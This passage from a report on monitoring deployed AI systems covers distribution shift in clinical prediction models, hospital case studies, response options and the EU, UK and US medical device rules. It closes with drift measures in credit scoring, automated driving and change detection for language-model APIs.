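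To estimate the effect, the team ran the model on past data every three months from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the correction made little difference to most predictions. It changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. LDH was only one of 48 features, and the researchers note that the same kind of shift in a more important feature could have had a larger effect.

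The simulation measured changes in the scores, not in patients' outcomes. 1% of 100,000 patients is still 1,000 people, and even a small change in score could delay a nurse's visit for someone close to a cut-off. Clalit's monitor found a real change with an identifiable cause, but this case is weak evidence that such monitoring prevents harm.

### Where the change occurred

If the cause is still unknown, staff can compare sites, devices and patient groups. Suppose the screening service has two cameras that each photograph 20 patients a day, and the overall share of poor images has risen from 10% to 15%. If the share is still 10% on one camera but 20% on the other, the clinic should inspect the second camera before it considers changing the model.

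When there are many features, a classifier can help narrow down which ones shifted. Guan and colleagues describe training one to tell live cases from reference cases, then ranking the features by how much they helped it do so. They also cite a pneumonia model that failed at a new hospital. Researchers drew a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, and linked the failure to a difference in the hospitals' policies for admitting patients to intensive care.

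A serious problem in a small group may not show up in the average. In New York, Noori and colleagues monitored an Epic Systems model that predicts whether patients will miss an appointment. For most of the day it predicted too many missed appointments, but in the evening it predicted that 31.7% would be missed when 58.5% were. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of all predictions. The evening patients were a different population, with women's health accounting for 42.2% of their appointments, compared with 5.9% at other times.

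Subasri and colleagues also found large differences between diagnostic groups in their study of Toronto hospitals. After one hospital changed how often it ordered the blood test BNP, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. After the change in D-dimer testing, it fell by 0.16 for patients with digestive diseases and 0.09 for those with circulatory diseases. Some of these declines may be due to chance, because there were more than a dozen groups to compare.

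A small patient group can easily cause an alarm. In the Bern pilot, a CUSUM chart tracked the difference in AUROC between men and women over 18-day periods. In early February 2026 the difference reached 0.311, and the chart's value briefly rose to 0.231, above the warning threshold of 0.225. Noori and colleagues concluded that small numbers had probably caused the spike. Only 64 of the 212 patients were women, and the team had estimated the chart's normal variation from two periods.

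### Identifying the type of shift

The right correction depends on the type of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues developed a method to separate label shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two in medical images without live labels. It uses the monitored model's outputs, which respond strongly to changes in disease frequency. It also uses features from a self-supervised network, which learns from images without labels and therefore retains details that have nothing to do with the disease. The method works as follows:

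1. Compare live and reference outputs with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, and their features with maximum mean discrepancy. Apply a Bonferroni correction to all the tests together. Continue only if at least one detects a shift.
2. Estimate from the outputs how common the disease is in the live data.
3. Resample the labelled reference cases so that the disease is equally common there.
4. Compare the features again. If they no longer differ, report a label shift.
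5. If they still differ, a covariate shift is present. Compare the outputs again too. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixed shift. Otherwise report a covariate shift alone.

Suppose the screening service begins to flag 178 patients per 1,000 instead of 139, and the method estimates that the disease's prevalence has doubled to 10%. The method would then build a reference sample in which 10% of patients have the disease. If the features of the live images match those of the sample, higher prevalence can explain the change. If they don't, the clinic should check whether the images come from a new camera or a different group of patients.

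Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, and repeated each simulation 200 times. The table gives the average share of shifts that the method identified correctly.

| Shift | Live images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 500 | 85% |
| Label shift | 1,000 | 95% |
| Change of scanner or image source | 500 (1,000 for mammograms) | 89% |
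| Label shift and covariate shift together | 1,000 | 85% |

Using both outputs and features was essential. With 250 mammography examinations, tests on outputs alone detected 25% of scanner changes, while tests on features from any of the trained networks detected at least 80%. The output tests detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of men and women among chest X-ray patients. A self-supervised network trained only on everyday photographs worked well, so a hospital may not need to train one on its own images.

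Mixed shifts were harder to identify in some collections. Even with 1,000 images, accuracy for both kinds of mixed shift was only 75–79% on one set of chest X-rays and on mammograms. The test with a perfect score on retinal photographs mixed collections from different countries and cameras, and that shift is probably easier to recognise than the change caused by one ageing camera.

The decision rules can also misclassify a shift. In step 4, a small live sample may keep a real difference in the features from reaching significance, and the method would then report a covariate shift as a label shift. If a new camera made every retina look slightly more diseased, the outputs could resemble those from an outbreak, and the method might report a mixed shift. The method has no category for concept shift, so staff have to investigate that using new labels or by asking whether guidelines or treatments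 have changed. It also can't distinguish a new scanner from a new patient group, so Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding recorded attributes.

Correcting for the wrong cause of an alarm can make predictions worse. If the prevalence of the disease had doubled from 5% to 10%, the clinic should multiply each patient's odds of disease by 2.11, which raises a predicted risk of 0.30 to about 0.48. But if a new camera had inflated the scores, 0.30 would already be too high, and the correction would increase the error.

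Once staff have a likely explanation, they can estimate the harm using reweighted reference cases or a random sample of new labels. They should express the harm in a measure that matters for the decision, such as missed patients per year, rather than the size of the shift.

### Published hospital cases

The best-known case of a hospital acting quickly is the University of Michigan's decision to switch off its sepsis model in April 2020. Nurses gave the first warning when they reported too many alerts. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the same model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after.

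Part of this increase came from a fall in the number of patients, as hospitals cancelled elective surgery. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day, that fall alone would have raised the share to 14%. But alerts also rose by 43%, to 1,363 a day. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the model may have been correctly identifying sicker patients. Pausing it was still defensible, because staff had to handle the extra alerts during an emergency and many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

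*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that ran in the background for a year in Amsterdam, without showing its predictions to doctors. It predicted whether blood cultures from emergency patients would reveal an infection. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell below its control limits, probably because COVID-19 had become milder and treatment rules had changed. The monthly AUROC and Brier score stayed within their limits, so the researchers did not correct the model.

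But their charts could have missed a moderate decline. The study covered 3,035 visits, with about 34 positive cultures a month. By a standard approximation, chance alone would give the monthly AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.05. A limit three standard deviations below the average of 0.78 would be about 0.63, so a lasting fall to 0.73 could easily have gone unnoticed.

Some shifts end before anyone could retrain the model. In the New York study, missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points during severe weather, and the model's AUROC fell by up to 0.084 from a baseline of 0.646. A clinic could rely less on the predictions on those days and resume normal use afterwards.

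Few hospitals have published a full account of an alarm, its cause, and the resulting decision. When Schinkel and colleagues searched the literature in May 2023, they found little research on performance drift in clinical prediction tools, and most of it tested retraining without first checking whether performance had declined. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed three uses of prediction models at two hospitals for four years, and its authors believed it was the first study of such scope. The Clalit case appears only in a supplementary note to the MedLog paper. Hospitals may be less willing to publish failures than successes, so the available cases can't show how often alarms lead to useful action.

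### Choosing a response

If staff find a fault, such as a wrong unit or a dirty lens, they should usually repair it and leave the model unchanged. The table compares the main responses when a repair is impossible or will take time.

| Response | When it fits | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | The estimated harm is small | A slow change may become harmful before anyone reviews it again |
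| Warn users | Clinicians can recognise the affected cases | Users may forget the warning or begin to distrust every result |
| Send cases to human review | Software can select the affected cases and reviewers have time | Reviewers may fall behind or approve answers too quickly |
| Recalibrate | The model still ranks patients well, but its risks are too high or too low | The correction can worsen the risks if staff misjudged the type of shift |
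| Change the threshold | The balance between missed patients and false flags is no longer acceptable | Fewer errors of one kind usually mean more of the other |
| Retrain | The relation between input and answer has changed, or a new kind of case has become common | The new model may do worse on rare cases |
| Withdraw | The harm is serious or unexplained, and a safe alternative exists | Patients lose the system's benefits |

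Human review suits problems that affect recognisable cases. Suppose half of the clinic's images are poor, and a specialist grades all 20 poor images each day. If the specialist finds every diseased patient among them, the service misses 25 patients a year instead of 100. This takes 5,000 extra gradings a year, and it won't work if the images are too blurred for the specialist to grade.

A model can also flag cases for review. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model that marks unfamiliar cases as "indeterminate" instead of giving a prediction. Like other methods that assess one case at a time, it offers little protection against a subgroup shift.

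Changing the threshold is quick but may add many false alarms. If the clinic could raise sensitivity from 0.80 back to 0.88 by flagging 18% of healthy patients instead of 10%, it would find 40 more diseased patients a year but wrongly flag 760 more healthy ones. The team in Bern changed the timing of alerts instead of the threshold. They found that 16.5% of alerts came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, so they withheld alerts during that hour.

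Schinkel and colleagues distinguish two cases for recalibrating a model whose performance has declined. If the outcome has become more or less common, hospitals can adjust the model's intercept, which raises or lowers the log-odds of every prediction by the same amount. If the mix of patients has changed, the model may need a fuller recalibration. Either correction can move patients across a fixed threshold, so staff need to check how the number of patients flagged would change.

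Retraining can correct more kinds of problem but carries more risk. Guan and colleagues warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned from earlier cases as it learns from new ones. A model retrained on a pandemic year might become worse at recognising a rare disease that few patients had that year. Including older cases in the new training data reduces this risk. The developer also has to validate the new version, and regulators may need to approve it.

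Subasri and colleagues tested several retraining schedules on archived records. Some updated the model at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days, while others updated it only when the monitor detected a shift. They report that updates triggered by a shift significantly improved performance during the pandemic. The test was a simulation, so it doesn't show whether a hospital could have obtained the labels and approved each new version in time.

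Withdrawing the system is safe only if something can replace it. Even when half its images are poor, the screening service misses an average of 0.4 diseased patients a day. If the clinic switched off the system and had nobody to grade the photographs, it would miss two a day.

### Setting a new reference

After accepting a lasting change, staff need a new reference. They should first check performance on labelled cases collected since the change, then restart any cumulative chart from zero. If they retrain the model, they also have to run the new version on the reference cases, because the old version's outputs and internal features no longer apply.

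A reference sample chosen too early can soon be out of date. At Clalit, a sample from June 2023 would have contained many LDH values from the old kit, and the share from the new kit would have kept growing. A separate reference for the new kit's results would avoid this problem.

Repeated updates can also hide a gradual decline. If a clinic accepts five changes that each lower sensitivity by one percentage point, no single change looks serious, but the total loss is five points. The clinic should keep the original validation results and compare current performance with both those results and the latest reference.

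### Deciding in advance who can act

Delays in deciding can cause more harm than delays in detection. When half of its images are poor, the screening service misses 0.16 more patients a day than usual. If only a committee that meets monthly can suspend the system, waiting 20 working days for a decision adds about three missed patients.

Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports on a talk in which Marcus Schabacker, head of the nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals to decide who has the authority to intervene before a tool is introduced. The article separates three decisions: overriding the system at once, suspending it across a unit, and judging that it is safe to use again. Drills and incident reviews can test whether the plan works. Wong and colleagues likewise think hospitals are responsible for being able to assess and disable AI alerts quickly.

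The plan should also define failure. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends setting limits for acceptable performance and planning how to remove a failing system safely. The same plan should apply if technical support ends, for example because the manufacturer goes out of business.

The screening service could base its limits on the number of missed patients. If 15% of images are poor, the service misses five more patients a year, and a named technician might have a week to inspect the cameras. At 30%, it misses 20 more, and the clinical lead might start human review of poor images the same day. At 50%, the lead could stop automated results for poor images without waiting for a meeting. Setting these limits beforehand makes it harder to excuse a bad result by pointing to the system's popularity or cost.

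Staff who receive many unexplained alarms may stop investigating them. In a trial of a tetanus model in Vietnam, clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts for patients with the most severe disease. Noori and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have been tired of alerts, unsure what they meant, or already aware that the patient was very ill. Those alerts were about patients, not the AI system, but staff could plausibly react similarly to a monitor's alarms, especially if only 28% of them are real.

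An alarm message should state which signal changed, by how much, since when and on which device, and name the person who must respond. That person should record the cause and the decision before closing the alarm. If staff find no cause for most of the alarms they investigate from one signal, the hospital should raise the alarm threshold for that signal, stop monitoring it or replace it with a better one.

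## What medical device rules require of monitoring

The general medical device laws of the EU, Great Britain and the United States don't mention distribution shift or require manufacturers to compare live data with validation data. EU and British law do require manufacturers to collect evidence of a device's performance for as long as it is in use, and a shift monitor can supply some of that evidence. US law relies more on reports of harm.

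| Rule or document | Status | What it asks of manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Articles 83–88 | Binding | Active collection of performance data, periodic reports, and reports of incidents and trends |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Adopted, but applies to medical devices only from 2 August 2028 | Monitoring of whether the system still meets the Act's requirements |
| Great Britain's surveillance regulations | Binding since 16 June 2025 | Much the same as the EU Regulation |
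| US reporting rules | Binding | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Not binding, and the plans are optional | Advance description of planned updates |
| FDA request for comment, September 2025 | Consultation | Nothing |
| FDA discussion paper, August 2026 | Consultation | Nothing |

### What EU law requires

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. The duties and deadlines below come from the original text, so manufacturers should check them against the current consolidated version, dated 19 July 2026.

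Article 83 requires every manufacturer to run a surveillance system that actively and systematically gathers data on a device's quality, performance and safety throughout its lifetime. The system must be proportionate to the device's risk class. According to *System and plan*, guidance from the Finnish medicines agency Fimea, manufacturers must collect information proactively as well as react to complaints and incident reports.

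Article 84 requires a written surveillance plan. Under Annex III, the plan must include indicators and threshold values for reassessing whether the device's benefits still outweigh its risks. A shift monitor could supply one of these indicators. For the invented screening system, the manufacturer could track the share of poor images, q. Overall sensitivity is 0.90 − 0.20q, so if the manufacturer wants a sensitivity of at least 0.85, the threshold for q is 25%.

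Articles 85 and 86 also require the manufacturer to summarise its findings in a report at least once a year for the two highest risk classes, IIb and III, at least every two years for class IIa, and when necessary for class I.

Article 88 is the closest the Regulation comes to requiring a statistical test. Manufacturers must report any statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of certain less serious incidents and expected side effects if the rise could alter the balance of benefit and risk. They must specify the statistical method and observation period in the surveillance plan. Because the test applies to incidents, it would not cover a rise in poor input images, though it might cover a rise in missed patients.

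A manufacturer could therefore probably comply without running a two-sample test, for example by having specialists grade a random sample of live cases. A manufacturer that neither collected labels nor monitored its inputs would find it much harder to show that it was actively gathering performance data.

The AI Act adds a second duty for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. Manufacturers can build this monitoring into the surveillance system they already have. Hospitals and other organisations that use a high-risk system must also monitor it according to its instructions and inform the provider of problems. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for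 AI in medical devices and other products with their own EU safety rules.

### One shift in the EU process

Suppose the screening system is a class IIb device, and the share of poor images at one clinic jumps from 10% to 50%. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. **Alert.** The clinic's monitor detects the change, and the clinic tells the manufacturer. A change in the data is not reportable in itself.
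2. **Benefit-risk review.** As Koch and colleagues explain, the judgement that a device is safe depends on its performance in validation. If it performs worse in use, the total harm from its errors may exceed the level that the manufacturer declared acceptable. Here the estimated sensitivity is 0.80, below the limit of 0.85, and the clinic will miss 40 more patients a year. The manufacturer must use this finding to update its benefit-risk determination.
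3. **Incident report.** The Regulation counts a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident. The incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in someone's health, which could include a missed patient losing their sight. The manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in health, and two days for a serious public health threat. A manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway.
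4. **Corrective action.** The manufacturer releases an update that sends poor images to a specialist. It informs the national regulator and the notified body, the organisation that certified the device. If the update is meant to reduce the risk of serious incidents, the manufacturer must report it to the regulator beforehand, unless the matter is urgent, and send users a safety notice that doesn't understate the risk. If the device no longer conforms to the Regulation, Article 10, which the compliance firm Advisera reprints, requires the manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall it.
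5. **Investigation.** After reporting a serious incident, the manufacturer has to investigate it and send the regulator a final report. It may not alter the device in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause without first informing the regulator. It should therefore keep the old software version and the logged inputs when it releases the update.
6. **Periodic report.** The manufacturer includes its conclusions and the action taken in the next annual report, which it makes available to the notified body.

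Even if the clinic could fix the cause on its own, the manufacturer would need to consider whether other clinics had the same problem and whether its instructions should include an image quality check.

The reporting deadlines don't encourage early detection, because they start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of an incident. Missed cases surface late, so a manufacturer with a poor monitor could learn of the harm many months afterwards and still report it on time, although it might have breached Article 83.

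### Great Britain

Great Britain's regulations are similar to the EU's. Manufacturers must have a surveillance system and a plan, and they have at most 15 days to report a serious incident. Northern Ireland applies the EU Regulation.

Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their oversight of medical AI from approval to real-world use during 2026. He expects this to bring conditional authorisation and new monitoring duties, but thinks they will help only if regulators enforce them and someone pays for them. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes an October 2026 conference at which US and UK regulators discussed frameworks, then still under development, that would better suit generative AI.

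### US reporting duties and change control plans

In the US, manufacturers generally must tell the FDA within 30 days if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days.

Such reports are better at revealing a broken device than a distribution shift. In the screening service, a missed patient's record doesn't show whether they are one of the 40 extra cases a year caused by poor images, so a doctor who discovers a missed case has little reason to suspect that the system has changed.

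Adverse event reports are also often incomplete. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found that much of the information was missing, vague or inaccurate. The reports also didn't cover whether the training and validation data were representative. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than for other devices cleared by the same route, which may be because AI devices are safer or because their errors are harder to notice.

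US quality rules also leave a gap. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that a design change triggers new verification after release. If a fixed model performs worse because its patients have changed, this doesn't trigger new verification, since the design is the same.

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer describe in its application future updates and how it will develop and test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates without a new application. For the screening system, a plan might allow the manufacturer to recalibrate the model when the disease becomes more common, provided the new version meets fixed limits on a set of recent labelled cases.

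Such plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), several years before Congress authorised them. The FDA issued its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan makes it easier to respond to a shift, but does not by itself require anyone to look for shifts.

When the FDA authorises a new type of device, it can require monitoring through "special controls", which are binding conditions for devices of that type. RAPS describes a 2024 meeting at which FDA advisers discussed monitoring plans for devices that use generative AI. Their suggestions included periodic reviews of chat transcripts and a central database of errors.

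On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists performance metrics, monitoring tools, data sources and triggers for reassessment among the topics. Anyone designing a shift monitor has to make decisions about these, but the request for comment imposes no requirements.

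### Less evidence before approval, more monitoring after it

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 covers generative devices, which produce text, images or audio and often accept open-ended questions. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page introducing the paper, the agency stresses that it is not proposing any policy. It also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers, though Lenz thinks it may need them for the monitoring ideas.

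The most important question in the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices is whether the agency should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists three possible forms of monitoring: repeating the premarket tests periodically, having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watching for drift. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, and how a manufacturer should handle changes another company makes to the underlying model.

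Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review, strongly favours the exchange and proposed a version of it to the FDA in 2024. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one population, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues after release and can find failures that nobody predicted. Its clients would benefit from cheaper approvals, but its point about populations is sound, because even a good premarket study can't include cameras that come out later.

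The main objection is that patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Suppose a manufacturer believes its screening system has a sensitivity of 0.88, but the true figure is 0.80. Detecting the difference takes about 119 diseased patients, whether the study happens before or after release. If it happens after release, the system will miss about ten more of those patients than the manufacturer expected. But delaying release also harms patients who have no other screening in the meantime.

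Shift detection can't make up for missing premarket evidence. If the system's sensitivity was 0.80 from the start, the live data may match the validation data perfectly, and a monitor that compares them will raise no alarm. Only labels would reveal the true sensitivity. A weak premarket study also gives the monitor a less reliable reference. Clinician review of real cases is therefore the best substitute among the three forms of monitoring under discussion, and probably the most expensive.

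Premarket evidence is limited. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* describes a study which found that only three of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices had been tested on whether they improved patients' health.

Earlier FDA guidance, described in a notice on GovInfo, the US government's publication site, already allows more uncertainty before approval for some breakthrough devices and devices for small patient groups, in exchange for controls afterwards. In Lenz's experience, however, the FDA has been reluctant to use this option.

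The consultation closed on 19 October 2026. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. Covington thinks formal policy could still take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

### How many devices have a surveillance plan

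A review of 692 devices by Muralidharan and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2024, found that 9.0% of them, or about 62, reported a prospective study for post-market surveillance. Dolin and colleagues cite this figure as the share of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools that have a surveillance plan, but it is less clear than that wording suggests.

The 91% figure suggests that hospitals and researchers can rarely find out from public documents how a manufacturer intends to check its product. It doesn't show that those devices go unmonitored. A prospective study is a narrower requirement than a plan, and a manufacturer might track complaints or monitor its inputs without running such a study, or without describing it in the documents the reviewers read.

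### Who should monitor

One reason to make manufacturers responsible for monitoring is that the law in the EU and Great Britain already requires them to carry out post-market surveillance. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's discussion paper also gives them the main responsibility, with a possible role for clinicians, hospitals and insurers. Manufacturers also hold the model and the validation data, and they can correct a fault everywhere at once.

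Manufacturers can also combine results from many sites. If a faulty update lowered the screening system's sensitivity from 0.88 to 0.80, one clinic would miss three more patients a month, which could easily be chance. Across 20 clinics, the monthly total of missed patients would rise from 96 to 160, which is too large an increase to be chance. But the manufacturer would see this only if the clinics reported their missed patients, and it has a commercial interest in not finding problems.

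Hospitals have the live data and the eventual diagnoses, and they know when they have replaced a camera or changed a referral policy. They can also find local problems that don't show up in a manufacturer's average. But many lack the staff to monitor every product. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the American Hospital Association, in comments to the FDA, asked that monitoring not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive" and pointed to disparities between hospitals.

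Monitoring fewer products would reduce the work. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes extra surveillance only for devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. If "unpredictable" were defined to exclude all fixed models, this surveillance would miss most of the shifts known from hospitals.

A two-sample test needs both the manufacturer's reference data and the hospital's live data, so neither can run it alone. For a recorded attribute such as image quality, the manufacturer can simply publish the share of poor images in its validation set, and the hospital can compare its own share. A classifier test needs the images themselves, so either one side has to give the other access to patient data or the manufacturer has to supply software that runs inside the hospital. A purchase contract could settle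 who runs the test, who provides labels and how soon each side must tell the other about an alarm.

An independent body could do some of the monitoring. On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the nonprofit ECRI, announced that it had received an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real-world use, according to Health Data Management. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework, which is meant to measure the devices' performance over time where clinicians use them. It has also expanded its network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals.

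## Monitoring outside medicine and monitoring language models

Like hospitals, banks have to judge a model before they know the outcomes it predicts. A credit scorecard estimates the probability that a customer will default, which usually means missing three payments in 12 months. A bank that approves 100 customers with an average risk of 5% has to wait a year to see whether about five of them default, and it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In the meantime, it can check whether its current customers resemble those whose records it used to build the scorecard.

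### Credit scoring and the population stability index

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe the population stability index (PSI) as the most widely used measure for this check. The bank divides customers into categories, such as income bands. If qⱼ is the share of customers in category j when the bank built the scorecard and Pⱼ is the share now, then

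PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ/qⱼ).

By a customary rule, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. Suppose one category rises from 10% to 15% and everyone else falls from 90% to 85%:

PSI = 0.05 × ln(0.15/0.10) − 0.05 × ln(0.85/0.90) = 0.0203 + 0.0029 = 0.023.

This is less than a quarter of the warning level. The category would have to reach about 21% before the index reached 0.1. If the invented screening service monitored poor images this way, it would be missing 11 more patients a year by the time it got a warning.

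The formula leaves out the number of customers, so the result is 0.023 whether the bank has 100 or a million. A two-sample test accounts for the number, and would detect this change 80% of the time with 686 customers in each group and almost always with 10,000.

Small samples cause the opposite problem. When nothing has changed, the index averages roughly (k − 1)(1/n + 1/m), where k is the number of categories and n and m are the numbers of reference and live cases. With ten score bands, a very large reference sample and one day's 40 patients, this average is about 0.23, so a clinic would exceed the warning level on most days. This explains the constant false alarms that Singh found with small daily batches. With 10,000 cases in each sample, the average is only 0.002. The same threshold is therefore far too low for a small clinic and far too high for a bank that wants to detect small changes.

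The index also becomes infinite if a category is empty in one of the samples, for example when a bank accepts its first online applications.

Banks also have reason to distrust ordinary significance tests, which can flag trivial changes when samples are large. A typical South African bank can score more than 10,000 new applicants a month. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5% between two samples of 100,000 customers. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although hardly anyone would call the population unstable. Their calculation treats the original 50% as exact. Allowing for chance in both samples raises the p-value to about 2.5%, which is still below the usual 5% threshold.

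They suggest measuring the size of the change instead. One of their measures divides each category's change by √(q(1 − q)) and takes an average weighted toward larger categories. For the rise from 10% to 15%, it equals 0.05/0.30, or 0.167. They recommend treating values above 0.1 as practically significant, so this measure flags the rise and could prompt a bank to investigate, while the population stability index does not flag it.

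None of these measures shows whether the scorecard has become less accurate. If a new lender checks every customer's credit record, each customer gains an enquiry and may look riskier, although nobody's ability to repay has changed. Two real changes can also cancel out in the average predicted risk. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend leaving out categories of applicant whom the bank would reject anyway, because changes in those categories don't affect its loans.

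### Automated driving

A car has to respond to an unfamiliar scene within moments, whereas a bank can wait a month to compare two groups of customers. If the car's camera takes 30 images a second, collecting 686 images takes about 23 seconds, in which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 635 metres. The car would therefore reach an overturned lorry before a two-sample test detected it. Neighbouring images are also nearly identical, so those 686 contain much less information than 686 separate examinations.

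The car therefore needs a detector for single images, with a much stricter threshold than hospitals typically use. A detector that passes 95% of ordinary images would flag 1.5 of them every second. Limiting false alarms to one in 100 hours of driving would mean wrongly flagging only one image in about 11 million, and a detector that strict would miss more unfamiliar scenes. The software could instead wait for ten flagged images in a row, which takes a third of a second, and the car travels about nine metres in that time at this speed. Waiting prevents false alarms from isolated mistakes, but not from a harmless roadside poster that looks strange in every image.

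Comparing batches is still useful for changes that develop slowly. A manufacturer could compare images from its whole fleet each week to find ageing lenses or cars that have started driving in a new city. It would then have to estimate the harm for each task separately, as the BDD100K driving scenes showed.

### What is different about language models

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. The messages can be about anything, the same message can produce different replies, and several replies may be acceptable. A hospital usually rents such a model through an API, an interface that lets the hospital's software send prompts to the supplier's computers. The supplier can change the model even if patients' questions stay the same.

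A monitor that compares only the messages can't detect such an update, for the same reason that it can't detect a new diagnostic guideline. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* distinguishes supplier updates from local changes, such as new laboratory analysers, because the two may need different monitoring.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main official report on monitoring. It describes best practices and validated methods as "nascent". The report draws on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers, with a focus on generative AI. It lists the difficulty of detecting declining performance and "drift" among the main barriers, along with a lack of reliable correct answers. It cites a healthcare proposal by Dolin and colleagues for both,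 so it is not fully independent confirmation that other fields have the same problems. The report collects experts' views and does not test how well any monitor works.

### Detecting a supplier's changes

AI suppliers can overlook faults in their own systems. In August and early September 2025, three faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem affected 16% of requests to one model at its peak but went unnoticed for weeks.

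A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect from average quality. Suppose a model normally gives a bad answer 10% of the time, and a fault raises this to 30% for 16% of requests. The overall share of bad answers rises only to 13.2%. Detecting that increase would take about 1,570 graded answers from before the fault and as many from after it.

In 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three unrelated product changes that affected different users at different times. The model's weights had not changed, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* adds that the API was unaffected. A customer who tested only the API would therefore have missed the problem. For the same reason, a hospital should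 test the complete product that its staff or patients use.

Customers can check for changes in the model itself without grading any answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly send a model the single letter "x" and record the logarithms of the highest probabilities it assigns to possible first tokens (words or parts of words) of its reply. These numbers vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the supplier's computers process other requests at the same time, so the researchers average them over each period and use a permutation test to compare the averages.

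They tried the method on 290 versions of five models, altered through changes such as light retraining or removing some weights. The table shows how well each method separated changed models from unchanged ones.

| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy on replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

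The 95% intervals for the top two methods overlap widely, so the difference in accuracy between them may be due to chance, but the difference in cost is much too large to be.

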